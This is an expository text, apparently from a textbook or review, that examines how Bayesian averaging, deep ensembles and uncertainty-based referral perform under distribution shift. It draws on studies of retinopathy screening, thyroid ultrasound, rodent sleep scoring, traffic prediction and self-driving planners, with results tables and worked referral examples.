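
Medical diagnosis is a good application for Bayesian averaging because hospitals usually have specialists who can take over the cases a network is unsure about. A network that loses some accuracy on a new scanner could still be useful if it were most uncertain about the cases it got wrong. Researchers have tested this on data from other countries, clinics and laboratories. Averaging often helped, but referring uncertain cases sometimes failed in ways that the usual measures of diagnostic performance did not reveal.

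### How a clinic's data differ from the training data

Scanners are the most obvious difference. In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise which part of a fetus an ultrasound image shows. Accuracy fell on images from another site with similarly advanced scanners, and fell further on images from African clinics with simpler ones. A hospital may also treat patients whose ages or ancestries are missing from the training set, or see more advanced disease.

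Images can also be faulty. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal, 2026) lists common faults in magnetic resonance scans: patient movement blurs the image, the sensor adds noise, metal implants can blank out patches, and a change of protocol alters the contrast. The study simulated eight such faults on synthetic brain scans. Severe noise reduced the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true tumour, from 0.990 to 0.089, where 1 is a perfect match. Uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout separated failed images from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.84. Because the heads and tumours were simulated, this is weak evidence about real scans.

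Labelling habits can differ too, which changes what counts as the right answer. Even if everyone labels alike, the share of patients with the disease can differ. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, trained networks on 5,000 images of thyroid nodules, of which 71.5% were malignant, and tested them on another collection in which 38.4% were. If benign nodules looked the same in both collections, and malignant ones did too, an image with a 50% probability of malignancy in the first would have a probability of only 20% in the second. Averaging over networks that all learned from the first collection does not correct this.

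### What referral can achieve

Suppose a network diagnoses 1,000 patients and gets 150 wrong, and the hospital sends the 200 least certain cases to a specialist. If the network's uncertainty is unrelated to its errors, those 200 cases contain about 30 errors. About 120 errors remain among the other 800 patients, so their error rate stays at about 15%. If the 200 cases contain half of all the errors, 75 remain among the 800, or 9.4%, and the specialist also reviews 125 patients whom the network diagnosed correctly. To reduce the error rate among the 800 to 5%, the referred cases would have to include 110 of the 150 errors.

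Referral can even raise the error rate among the remaining patients. If the network is so confident about its mistakes that only 10 of them are among the 200 referred cases, the error rate among the rest rises to 17.5%.

If a published study refers half of its cases, random referral would catch half of the errors. Any additional errors caught are due to the uncertainty estimates.

### Retinopathy networks tested in another country

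Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. In *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019) trained small convolutional networks on retina photographs from the United States to detect whether the disease was at least moderate. They then tested the networks on photographs from India, which came from different equipment and a different population.

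The table gives the error rate on all photographs and on the half that remained after referral. The "errors referred" columns, calculated from the published accuracies, give the share of errors that were in the referred half.

| Method | US: error, all | US: error, after referral | US: errors referred | India: error, all | India: error, after referral | India: errors referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
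| Single network | 15.8% | 13.9% | 56% | 23.5% | 22.5% | 52% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 15.5% | 8.7% | 72% | 21.4% | 15.9% | 63% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 15.7% | 11.9% | 62% | 22.8% | 18.9% | 59% |
| Deep ensemble | 15.4% | 10.1% | 67% | 21.2% | 15.7% | 63% |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 14.7% | 7.6% | 74% | 20.6% | 12.9% | 69% |

Every method made more errors on the Indian photographs, and referral caught a smaller share of those errors. Referral based on the single network's uncertainty was hardly better than random referral there. Monte Carlo dropout used the same trained weights as the single network and differed only in leaving dropout on at prediction time and averaging 100 passes. The gain from 52% to 63% therefore comes from this averaging.

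Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, extended this benchmark to twelve methods and a network with about ten times as many weights. Their ensembles had three members. They also report the diagnostic AUC, which is the chance that the network gives a randomly drawn diseased eye a higher probability of disease than a randomly drawn healthy one. These were the results for six of the methods, again with half of the photographs referred:

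| Method | US: accuracy | India: accuracy | US: errors referred | India: errors referred | India: diagnostic AUC, all | India: diagnostic AUC, after referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 88.6% | 86.2% | 82% | 55% | 0.922 | 0.801 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.9% | 86.8% | 86% | 55% | 0.940 | 0.874 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 85.7% | 84.1% | 81% | 75% | 0.914 | 0.938 |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3% | 87.5% | 86% | 70% | 0.942 | 0.912 |
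| Ensemble of dropout networks | 91.6% | 87.6% | 87% | 52% | 0.941 | 0.868 |
| Ensemble of mean-field networks | 87.8% | 87.0% | 81% | 76% | 0.932 | 0.949 |

The ensemble of dropout networks was the best method on both sets of photographs in the 2019 study. In the later study it was still the best on US photographs, but its referrals on Indian photographs were almost random. Mean-field variational inference, the least accurate method in the table, was among the best at referring errors in India. Choosing a method by its performance on US data would therefore have led to poor referrals in India. The two studies differ in network size, image processing and the number of passes per prediction (five instead of 100 for each dropout network), and neither tested which of these differences explains the reversal.

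Referral lowered the diagnostic AUC for nine of the twelve methods on the Indian photographs, although it raised accuracy for all twelve. To see how both can happen, suppose that 1,000 patients remain after referral. The network gives all 900 healthy patients a 1% probability of disease. Of the 100 diseased patients, it gives 50 a probability of 99% and the other 50 a probability of 1%. Accuracy is 95%, but the AUC is 0.75 because half of the diseased patients receive the same probability as the healthy ones. These confident misses are the most dangerous errors, since no specialist will see them.

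Standard checks would not have revealed the problem. Band and colleagues cite a minimum standard from Britain's National Health Service for automated screening, which requires a network to detect 85% of diseased eyes and clear 80% of healthy ones. Only the dropout methods met it on US photographs, while nearly all methods met it on Indian photographs. The standard covers only the diagnoses, so a network can meet it even if its uncertainty estimates are useless for referral.

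### More certain about foreign photographs

Band and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty, measured by the entropy of the prediction, distinguishes Indian photographs from US ones. The deep ensemble's AUROC was 0.417, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so its predictions tended to be more certain for the Indian photographs. The MAP estimate scored 0.376, so ensembling brought the AUROC closer to chance. Only mean-field variational inference and its ensemble exceeded 0.5, at 0.512 and 0.524.

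Greater certainty on the Indian photographs is hard to justify, because all twelve methods were less accurate on them. Calibration error also rose, from 0.06 to 0.08 for the deep ensemble and from 0.02 to 0.09 for the ensemble of dropout networks. The diagnostic AUC before referral was nevertheless higher for the Indian photographs. This is possible because a network can rank patients well even if its 50% cut-off between "healthy" and "diseased" is in the wrong place for a new population.

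Band and colleagues repeated their tuning with 733 Indian photographs included in the validation data but not the training data. This improved both accuracy and referral on the Indian test photographs. This method requires local labels, though, which a clinic in a country with little screening may not have.

### Severe disease missing from the training data

In a second test, Band and colleagues trained networks only on eyes with no, mild or moderate retinopathy, then evaluated them on severe cases. Every test image showed the disease, so accuracy is the share that the networks classified as needing attention. The table includes an ensemble using radial variational inference, a variant of the mean-field method that samples the weights differently.

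| Method | Severe cases recognised | After referring half | AUROC for detecting severe cases as unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 74.4% | 93.2% | 0.440 |
| Deep ensemble | 74.5% | 89.8% | 0.568 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 86.4% | 99.5% | 0.349 |
| Ensemble of radial variational networks | 54.4% | 58.0% | 0.797 |

The radial ensemble was by far the best at detecting that severe cases were unfamiliar, but by far the worst of these four methods at diagnosing them. A hospital that chose it for its detection score would have missed many more severe cases. Monte Carlo dropout had the lowest detection score, mostly because severe retinopathy shows many of the same signs as moderate retinopathy, only more strongly, so a good network can diagnose it confidently and correctly.

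The deep ensemble did not recognise more of the severe cases than the MAP estimate. It did slightly worse after referral, but that difference is within the variation between runs. Averaging the networks' predictions cannot help much if they all miss the same severe cases.

### Sleep scoring across laboratories and species

Sørensen and colleagues tested Bayesian averaging under natural shifts between laboratories and species, using recordings from mice and rats instead of patients. The task was to label each four-second window of a brain and muscle recording as waking, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. They trained on 169 day-long recordings from ordinary laboratory mice. The five shifted cohorts contained 28 recordings from narcoleptic mice and four to eight each from three outside laboratories, including one cohort of rats.

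Sørensen and colleagues compared nine approximate Bayesian methods on two networks, U-Sleep and CNN-GRU. U-Sleep is a convolutional network originally designed for human sleep. CNN-GRU combines convolutions with a component that carries information from one window to the next. The main score was macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the three sleep stages, so a rare stage counts as much as a common one. A stage's F1 score combines the share of the network's labels for that stage that are correct with the share of the stage's true cases that the network finds.

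| Method | U-Sleep: macro F1, unshifted | U-Sleep: macro F1, shifted | U-Sleep: log-likelihood, shifted | CNN-GRU: macro F1, unshifted | CNN-GRU: macro F1, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 89.7 | 76.0 | −0.481 | 90.5 | 77.1 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 89.7 | 76.0 | −0.481 | 90.5 | 77.1 |
| SWA (weight averaging) | 91.5 | 78.0 | −0.435 | 91.7 | 77.2 |
| SWAG | 91.7 | 79.2 | −0.376 | 91.8 | 78.8 |
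| Variational gradient descent | 90.6 | 75.2 | −0.473 | 91.5 | 79.2 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 90.5 | 79.6 | −0.415 | 90.8 | 77.4 |
| SGLD | 91.7 | 80.6 | −0.362 | 91.2 | 78.7 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.7 | 82.1 | −0.299 | 91.3 | 79.7 |
| MultiSWA | 91.9 | 82.2 | −0.315 | 91.9 | 77.7 |
| MultiSWAG | 91.9 | 82.5 | −0.311 | 91.9 | 78.9 |

(Variational gradient descent fixes the width of the Gaussian over the weights and learns only its centre.)

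On the shifted cohorts, the best method for each network raised macro F1 from 76.0 to 82.5 with U-Sleep and from 77.1 to 79.7 with CNN-GRU. On unshifted recordings, the same methods gained only 2.2 and 0.8 points. Averaging therefore seems to have given some protection against the shift itself. With U-Sleep, the MAP estimate lost 13.7 points in the move to new cohorts, while MultiSWAG lost 9.4. In the natural shifts that Seligmann and colleagues tested, by contrast, the lead over the MAP estimate was about as large before the shift as after it.

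The size of the gain is uncertain because the MAP scores are averages over only five training runs, with margins of error of 4.4 points for U-Sleep and 3.2 for CNN-GRU. The CNN-GRU gain is smaller than its margin. The wide margins suggest that some single networks did much worse than others on the new cohorts. If so, an ensemble is useful partly because it keeps a laboratory from relying on one network that happened to train badly.

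The last-layer Laplace approximation matched the MAP estimate to every published digit, on both networks, with and without a shift. A likely reason is posterior contraction. The likelihood treats each of the about 3.65 million labelled training windows as separate evidence about the weights, which may make the Gaussian over the last layer so narrow that every sample from it gives nearly the same prediction. But thousands of windows from the same mouse provide little information about how another laboratory's recordings will look. The approximation also leaves out uncertainty about the earlier layers.

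Of the methods that helped consistently, SWAG needed the least compute, because it starts from a single trained network. It raised macro F1 on the shifted cohorts by 3.2 and 1.7 points. It also beat SWA, which uses only the centre of SWAG's Gaussian, on every measure averaged over the shifted cohorts, and MultiSWAG did the same against MultiSWA. Modelling the shape of each mode therefore helped here, unlike in most of Jordahn and colleagues' results for large ensembles. MultiSWAG ranked best on average by log-likelihood across all cohorts and both networks, but the deep ensemble had a higher average log-likelihood on the shifted cohorts.

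Spindle, a sleep-scoring model from 2019, scored 79.6 on the shifted cohorts without averaging over the weights, level with the best CNN-GRU ensemble and three points below the best U-Sleep ensemble. Spindle combines a convolutional network with a hidden Markov model, which describes how likely each sleep stage is to follow another. Knowledge of these transitions may carry over to new laboratories better than details of the signal do. But four of the five shifted cohorts come from the dataset that Spindle's developers assembled, so its design may suit them unusually well. Its probabilities were also poor, with a log-likelihood of −0.676.

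### Disagreement between experts

Two experts had independently scored the recordings from the outside laboratories, so Sørensen and colleagues could test whether networks were less certain where the experts disagreed. They were to some degree, with AUROCs from 0.71 to 0.77 across all methods. But the MAP estimates scored 0.76 and 0.75. None of the nine methods improved on them by more than 0.02, and several did worse.

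Experts probably disagree mainly because the signal is ambiguous or because their scoring habits differ. A single network can learn this kind of uncertainty from ordinary labels, by giving two stages similar probabilities. Averaging over weights adds a separate kind, uncertainty about which network is right. Sørensen and colleagues checked this by splitting the uncertainty into these two parts. The part from disagreement between networks was generally worse at predicting expert disagreement, and the other part was not consistently better than the total.

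Averaging did help detect artefacts, though not always by much. The U-Sleep MAP estimate scored 0.44 at detecting windows that experts had marked as faulty, so it tended to be more certain about faulty windows than about clean ones. SGLD raised this score to 0.66. MultiSWA raised the CNN-GRU score from 0.54 to 0.71.

For referral, the choice of network mattered as much as the method. With U-Sleep, all three ensemble methods roughly halved the area under the risk-coverage curve, from 0.054 to between 0.026 and 0.028. The gains were smaller with CNN-GRU, where MultiSWAG reduced the area only from 0.055 to 0.048.

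### A separate detector for new scanners

One network can provide the uncertainty used to decide whether to refer a patient, while another detects a new scanner. Wong and colleagues trained networks on four tasks using the same fetal ultrasound images. The clinically useful task was to name the part of the body in view. The others were to identify the scanner model, the type of image and the mother's weight group. For each task, they measured uncertainty in eight ways, including Monte Carlo dropout and a lightweight ensemble in which several output layers share one network.

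Networks that had learned to identify the scanner were the best at detecting images from other sites with almost every uncertainty measure. This makes sense because they had to learn how texture and noise differ between machines. Networks trained on body parts were much better at detecting unfamiliar anatomy from the original site.

Wong and colleagues then used each network's uncertainty to decide when the body-part classifier should abstain. For this task, the scanner networks' uncertainty worked less well than the body-part classifier's own. An image from a different machine is often still easy to classify, so referring it to a specialist wastes the specialist's time. A hospital could run both a system that monitors whether incoming data have changed and one that refers patients to specialists. Wong and colleagues recommend choosing the uncertainty measure for the first by how well it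 detects changes, and for the second by how well the classifier performs after abstention.

### Segmentation and the choice of what to review

A segmentation network labels every pixel of an image, for example as blood vessel or background, and a reviewer can check only the uncertain regions. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) compared Monte Carlo dropout with test-time augmentation on retinal photographs. Test-time augmentation runs flipped and rotated copies of an image through one network and measures how much the outputs differ. It averages over versions of the input, so it does not approximate the posterior over weights.

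Test-time augmentation detected wrongly labelled pixels with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.833 for a deep ensemble and 0.722 for dropout. Sending the most uncertain quarter of the pixels for review reduced the error rate among the rest by 80% with augmentation and by 42% with dropout. On two other image collections, one of them from children, the Dice score fell by up to 6.5 points, while the AUROC for detecting errors stayed above 0.83. The uncertainty estimates therefore remained informative after the shift, unlike in Band and colleagues' test on Indian photographs. However, the original test set had only 20 images.

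*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* applied dropout only just before the final layer. In a follow-up, *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*, Maganti and Gowda (2026) applied it in several layers and found that the earlier results had seriously understated its performance. With 50 passes, dropout scored 0.857 on the same retinal dataset, almost matching six-copy augmentation at 0.858. With equal numbers of passes, augmentation was still ahead.

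Deep ensembles did worse than augmentation on that dataset, better on a second set of retinal images and on skin lesions, and about equally well on intestinal polyps. In four of nine comparisons, the method with the higher AUROC did not catch more errors when reviewers could check a fifth of the pixels. These tests did not involve a shift, so they show only that the ranking of methods changes with the dataset and the metric even without one.

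### Why a threshold may not carry over

The retinopathy comparisons referred a fixed share of the images, which requires ranking a whole batch. A clinic that sees patients one at a time needs a referral threshold instead. Sadib and colleagues tested how such thresholds perform when applied unchanged to a new dataset.

They trained an ensemble of five networks and measured the members' disagreement by mutual information:

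MI = H(average of the members' probabilities) − average of H(each member's probability)

Here H is the entropy. If two members predict probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 that a nodule is malignant, the average is 0.5 and the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. If both predict 0.5, the average is the same but the mutual information is zero, because both predictions mark the image as ambiguous.

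The system sent images with high mutual information to a radiologist. Among the others, it suggested no biopsy if the probability of malignancy was very low, recommended a biopsy if it was high, and sent the rest to the radiologist too. Sadib and colleagues set the thresholds on the first collection, aiming to let 80% of images past the disagreement check. They then applied the same rule to the second collection:

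| Measure | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic AUC | 0.938 | 0.787 |
| Calibration error (ECE) | 0.014 | 0.190 |
| Share sent to a radiologist | 31.1% | 63.0% |
| Share of biopsy recommendations that were malignant | 95.1% | 62.4% |

The ensemble did become less certain on the new images, as its advocates would hope, and the radiologist's workload doubled. But the system was still confident in many wrong answers. Of the 221 nodules for which it recommended a biopsy, about 83 were benign. It advised against a biopsy for only six images, none of them malignant, which is too few to judge whether that advice is safe. A stricter rule, which Sadib and colleagues had chosen in advance for this test, sent 83.7% of the images to a radiologist, so the system decided few cases itself.

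The lower share of malignant nodules explains part of the decline. If the system had treated benign and malignant nodules as before, the change in their proportions would have reduced the share of correct biopsy recommendations from 95% to about 83%. The rest of the fall, to 62%, must have other causes, such as different equipment or different cropping of the images around the nodule.

The thresholds were unstable even within the first collection. When Sadib and colleagues set them five times, each time on a different set of 400 images from that collection, the probability below which the system suggested no biopsy ranged from 0.01 to 0.38, and the share of images sent to a radiologist ranged from 23% to 39%. The ensemble's confidence also ranked errors better than mutual information did on the first collection, with an area under the risk-coverage curve of 0.031 against 0.045 (lower is better).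 Mutual information measures disagreement between the ensemble's members, so it is low for images on which they all give similarly uncertain predictions, and many errors occur on those images.

A threshold can also fail by referring too few patients. Most of Band and colleagues' methods were more certain about Indian photographs than US ones, so a threshold set in the United States would probably have referred fewer patients in India, even though the error rate was higher there. Anyone monitoring the number of referrals would then have seen no sign of a problem.

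A hospital can check a threshold only by having specialists label some of its own cases, including cases the network was confident about. Small samples give imprecise estimates. If the true error rate among accepted patients is 9.4%, as in the referral example, an estimate from 200 of them has a margin of error of about four percentage points. Sadib and colleagues recommend recalibrating at each site, validating the thresholds and running a trial in the actual workflow before clinical use.

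Such a trial would also test the referral figures' assumption that specialists get every referred case right. Cases that are uncertain for a network are often hard for people too. If specialists misdiagnosed 10% of the 200 referred patients in the example, they would add 20 errors to the 75 among the other 800, raising the overall error rate from 7.5% to 9.5%. The studies discussed here all used stored images or recordings, so they did not measure how specialists respond to a network's referrals or whether patients benefit.

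## Distribution shift in autonomous driving

A specialist can review a doubtful scan later, but a self-driving car has to choose its next movement several times a second, often with nobody ready to take over. At 50 km/h, it travels 14 metres every second. Its choices also affect its later camera images, whereas misreading one patient's scan doesn't change the next patient's scan. If the car steers slightly too far to the left, its next image shows the road from a position that human drivers seldom take, and its network may have no training data from there.

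An uncertainty estimate is therefore of little use to a car without a rule for acting on it.

### Planning with an ensemble

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, proposed such a rule, called robust imitative planning. (Filos also led the 2019 retinopathy comparison.) It works as follows:

1. Train K networks on recordings of expert driving. A plan y is a sequence of future positions. Given a scene x, network k assigns the plan a likelihood q_k(y | x), which is high if the expert would probably have driven that way.
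2. Combine the K log-likelihoods of a plan into one score. The most cautious version takes the lowest of them, and a milder version takes their average.
3. Add a term that rewards plans ending near the destination G, and adjust the plan step by step to maximise the total. For the cautious version, the chosen plan is y* = argmax over y of [ min over k of log q_k(y | x) + log p(G | y) ].
4. Compute the variance of the K log-likelihoods for the chosen plan. In the adaptive version, if the variance exceeds a threshold, the car asks an expert to demonstrate what to do, follows the demonstration and updates the networks with it.

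Suppose three networks give two plans these relative likelihoods:

| Plan | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Mean | Geometric mean | Lowest | Variance of the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 3.2 |
| Stay behind | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

A Bayesian model average takes the mean of the likelihoods, so it would score overtaking higher than staying behind. Both versions of robust imitative planning score staying behind higher. The version that averages logarithms ranks plans by the geometric mean of their likelihoods, which is low if even one network gives the plan a very low likelihood. The method uses an ensemble as an approximate posterior, but it is more cautious than the Bayesian average.

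Filos and colleagues tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator. The networks learned from the simulator's autopilot in one town, then drove on roads unlike any in that town. These were the shares of trips that reached the destination without an infraction:

| Method | Unusual turns | Busy town | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74.3% | 47.1% | 70.0% | 20.0% |
| Ensemble, highest score | 68.6% | 50.9% | 75.0% | 6.0% |
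| Ensemble, average score | 84.3% | 64.5% | 97.5% | 38.0% |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 87.1% | 62.7% | 87.5% | 42.0% |

The "highest score" version rates each plan by the best score any network gives it. It did worse than a single network on unusual turns and roundabouts, so having several networks did not help by itself. The cautious version's gain came from avoiding plans that some networks scored badly, but on unusual turns its lead over the single network was within the variation between runs.

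Even the cautious version failed on 58% of roundabout trips. This is not surprising, since none of the networks was trained on roundabouts, and the plan they rate least badly can still be wrong.

The disagreement did give some warning. For each method, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and looked at the uncertainty four seconds before the crash, which is usually enough time to stop at 50 km/h. The ensemble's variance was a useful predictor of the crash, while the single network's likelihood was not.

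On the tasks where the ensemble did worst, asking an expert for help raised the success rate, and more demonstrations raised it further. However, the expert was the simulator's autopilot, which was always available and responded immediately, whereas a human would need time to understand the scene. Filos and colleagues also acknowledge that a network updated in this way can forget what it learned earlier and may need many demonstrations.

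### Predicting traffic in new cities

A car also has to predict where other vehicles will go. Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) studied this with *Shifts*, a collection of datasets that includes 600,000 ten-second traffic scenes from the self-driving fleet of the Russian company Yandex. Given a map and five seconds of movement, a network predicts the next five seconds. The training scenes came from Moscow in dry weather, and the shifted test scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, some in rain, sleet or snow.

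Malinin and colleagues adapted robust imitative planning to this task, using two kinds of network. The error in the table is the average distance in metres between predicted and actual positions, weighted by the confidence in each predicted path. To test whether uncertainty was related to error, they replaced predictions with the true paths, starting with the most uncertain predictions, and measured the area under the curve of remaining error. If uncertainty were unrelated to error, this area would be half the original error, which the fifth column gives.

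| Network | Error: Moscow | Error: shifted | Area under error curve | Area if unrelated | AUROC for detecting shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, single | 1.10 | 1.41 | 0.293 | 0.582 | 0.528 |
| Recurrent, ensemble of five | 1.03 | 1.30 | 0.258 | 0.541 | 0.521 |
| Flow-based, single | 1.55 | 1.88 | 0.458 | 0.809 | 0.518 |
| Flow-based, ensemble of five | 1.42 | 1.75 | 0.411 | 0.745 | 0.509 |

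The ensembles' uncertainty tracked error fairly well, with areas about half as large as they would be if uncertainty were unrelated to error. But the single networks did nearly as well relative to their own errors, so ensembling did little to improve the ranking. Ensembling reduced the error by 7–8%, both in Moscow and in the new cities. This resembles Seligmann and colleagues' results on natural shifts, where much of the gain was a general improvement rather than specific protection against shift.

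The result also depended on the error measure. With a measure based on log-likelihood, ensembling reduced the area for the recurrent network from 12.9 to 10.6 but raised it for the flow-based network from 14.3 to 15.2.

None of the networks could distinguish the new cities from Moscow much better than chance, although the recurrent ensemble's error was 26% higher in the new cities. Malinin and colleagues suggest this is because the future is very uncertain in all the scenes. A network often can't predict whether a car at a junction will turn left or right, in Moscow or anywhere else, and this ambiguity may hide the extra uncertainty from an unfamiliar city.

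Their weather data support this explanation. When ensembles of decision trees classified rain and snow in unfamiliar climates, measures of total uncertainty detected the shift with an AUROC of about 0.67, while measures of disagreement between the members reached 0.84. Measuring disagreement separately might help with traffic too.

Failing to detect a new city need not be dangerous, since a car mainly needs to know which predictions are likely to be wrong.

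### Detecting shift without an ensemble

De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, detect unfamiliar traffic with a separate tool. It uses the fact that a car already knows how nearby vehicles moved over the last few seconds. They keep the first part of a trained prediction network fixed and train a new output stage to predict the second half of this past movement from the first half. The car can check that prediction immediately. The warning score is the size of the gradient

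S = ‖∇_h L_past‖

where L_past is the prediction loss on the second half and h is the input to the last layer. The score is large if a small change in the network's internal signals would change the loss a lot.

On the Shifts traffic scenes, this score had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.52 and 0.51 for the two five-member ensembles. The loss alone reached only 0.51, so the gradient was essential. The ensemble figures come from the 2021 study, which used different networks, so this is not a controlled comparison with ensembling. An ensemble of De Vita and colleagues' own network might have done better.

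De Vita and colleagues also tested the score on Argoverse, another traffic dataset, after removing left turns, right turns or fast driving from the training data. The AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.79, but unfamiliar scenes often had smaller gradients than familiar ones, the reverse of what happened on Shifts. They attribute this reversal to unstable training. The reversal is a serious problem in practice, because a car's designers would have to know in advance whether a large or a small gradient indicates an unfamiliar scene.

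In a simple motorway simulator, the score predicted collisions one second ahead with an AUROC of 0.96 at both intersections and roundabouts. A car that braked at 8 m/s² for that second would slow from 50 km/h to about 21 km/h, which would make a crash much less severe but might not prevent it.

Half of the test episodes ended in a collision, but collisions are rare in real traffic. If the score wrongly exceeded its threshold in 1% of checks, a car that checked it ten times a second would get a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Any detector, including an ensemble, has this problem.

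### Shift caused by a system's own actions

*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lets planners control a simulated car, because comparing predictions with a recording can't show how a car's own errors build up. It tests five planners developed for nuPlan, a benchmark with recordings from the United States and Singapore, on 1,182 scenes that drones recorded in four German cities and San Francisco. A second test adds noise to the car's acceleration and steering, either independent from moment to moment or correlated over about half a second, as in a gust of wind.

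The scores below combine safety, progress and comfort, with a maximum of 100. The noise figures are for the strongest noise in familiar regions.

| Planner | Familiar regions | New cities | Independent noise | Correlated noise | New cities: trips without at-fault collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.8 | 48.1 | 76.5 | 70.5 | 89.3% |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 84.3 | 34.0 | 52.0 | 42.7 | 86.0% |
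| PLUTO (imitation and rules) | 92.9 | 36.7 | 67.9 | 63.4 | 89.0% |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 89.9 | 37.5 | 63.4 | 52.9 | 78.9% |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 93.9 | 72.6 | 88.4 | 87.1 | 89.3% |

Four of the planners performed almost equally well in familiar regions, so those results did not predict how much they would differ elsewhere. Correlated noise did more harm than independent noise because repeated pushes in the same direction move the car steadily away from the positions in the human recordings. The imitation planners had trained on recovering from artificially disturbed positions, but Canevaro and colleagues attribute their failure to learning from recordings without having to correct their own driving errors. CaRL learned by trial and error in simulation, so it had practised recovering from its own mistakes.

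CaRL's lead in new cities may be partly due to its training reward, which resembles the benchmark's score. CaRL also caused collisions as often as the rule-based planner did, and scored higher mainly because it made more progress along the route.

Canevaro and colleagues describe none of the five planners as Bayesian or as an ensemble, so we can't tell from their results whether averaging would help. Averaging seems unlikely to supply a skill that every member of an ensemble lacks. If all the members learned only by imitating recordings, none would have been trained to correct its own drift, although disagreement among them might still give a warning.

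Even that warning can fail. *Better Calibrated, Better Planned* (Casado-Pérez, Popović and colleagues, 2026) simulated fleets of four boats mapping oil spills. A network used the boats' measurements to estimate the whole spill and how uncertain that estimate was at each point. A planner then sent the boats towards uncertain places, and the network updated its estimate using their new measurements. In training, the boats had followed random paths, and typically 22% of their measurements fell on oil. When a deep network's uncertainty guided the fleet, the share rose to between 49% and 82%.

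With a planner that looked several steps ahead, an ensemble of five networks reached its lowest error, 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1, after a fifth of the mission. By the end, its error had risen to 0.135, although its uncertainty had fallen. Another model reconstructed the spills from the same measurements with an error of 0.020, so the boats had collected good data. The ensemble was making errors on measurements that were far more concentrated on oil than its training data.

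To check this, Casado-Pérez and colleagues applied the same paths to unrelated spills, so that fewer measurements fell on oil. In the affected fleets, this generally reduced the ensemble's excess error over the better model by 27–45%. The concentration of measurements on oil therefore explains a good part of the failure, but not all. The ensemble had also been less accurate on ordinary test data, with an error of 0.084 against the better model's 0.036.

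Monte Carlo dropout avoided this failure, with its error falling from 0.102 on the shortest missions to 0.067 on the longest. The most accurate model used evidential learning, in which a single network outputs the parameters of a distribution that describes its uncertainty, without averaging over weights. This result is not a good reason to prefer evidential networks everywhere, because *probly* (2026) found them among the worst methods at detecting unfamiliar images in ImageNet tests, while deep ensembles beat a single network.

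The boat study applies only partly to cars. The boats sought out uncertain places, but a car would normally avoid them, as robust imitative planning does. The same feedback loop could still arise if a company used an ensemble's uncertainty to choose which roads to record next. With cars too, tests on a fixed dataset can miss a failure that appears only when a system's choices determine its inputs. The ensemble's confidence therefore has to be tested while the ensemble is in control, as Filos and colleagues did with their crash scenes.

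### Computing cost

A car has little time for the extra computation that an ensemble needs. *Mimir* (Xing, Zheng et al., 2025) reports speeds of 12 and 39 frames per second for two recent driving planners. Running five copies of the slower planner one after another would reduce its speed to 2.4 plans per second. A car at 50 km/h would then travel almost six metres between plans, instead of just over one. Running the copies in parallel avoids the delay but requires more hardware and power.

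Xing and colleagues cite this as a drawback of ensembles. Their planner uses one network that predicts a Laplace distribution (unrelated to the Laplace approximation) over the car's position four seconds ahead. Like any single network, it can represent ambiguity but not disagreement between networks.

The boat study timed smaller networks on a server's graphics processor. A prediction typically took 4 milliseconds with the evidential network, 16 with the ensemble of five and 137 with 30 passes of Monte Carlo dropout. If a car plans ten times a second, only dropout would exceed the 100 milliseconds available. De Vita and colleagues' detector took 3 to 4 milliseconds per step.

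An ensemble can avoid repeating most of its computation if several output stages share one encoder, the part of the network that processes the scene. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses this design and measures how much the output stages disagree. However, if the shared encoder misses a pedestrian, all the output stages will probably miss the pedestrian too.

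Shortcuts in planning can also hurt performance under distribution shift. Filos and colleagues tried choosing from 64 fixed plans instead of optimising a new one. This was 20 times faster and worked equally well in familiar scenes, but noticeably worse in unfamiliar ones.

### What an uncertain car can do

A car that detects high uncertainty in its predictions can slow down, choose a plan that all its networks rate as acceptable, pull over, or ask a person for help. Whether each option is safe depends on the situation. For example, stopping is safe in a car park but can be dangerous on a motorway or in the middle of a junction.

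The robotaxi company Waymo combines several of these options. According to its support page, a car may pull over or, if it determines that this is safest, stop in the road. A car can also contact remote staff about a confusing situation (Waymo, 2024). While it waits for a reply, it stays in control and keeps using its own sensors. It resolves most such situations without help.

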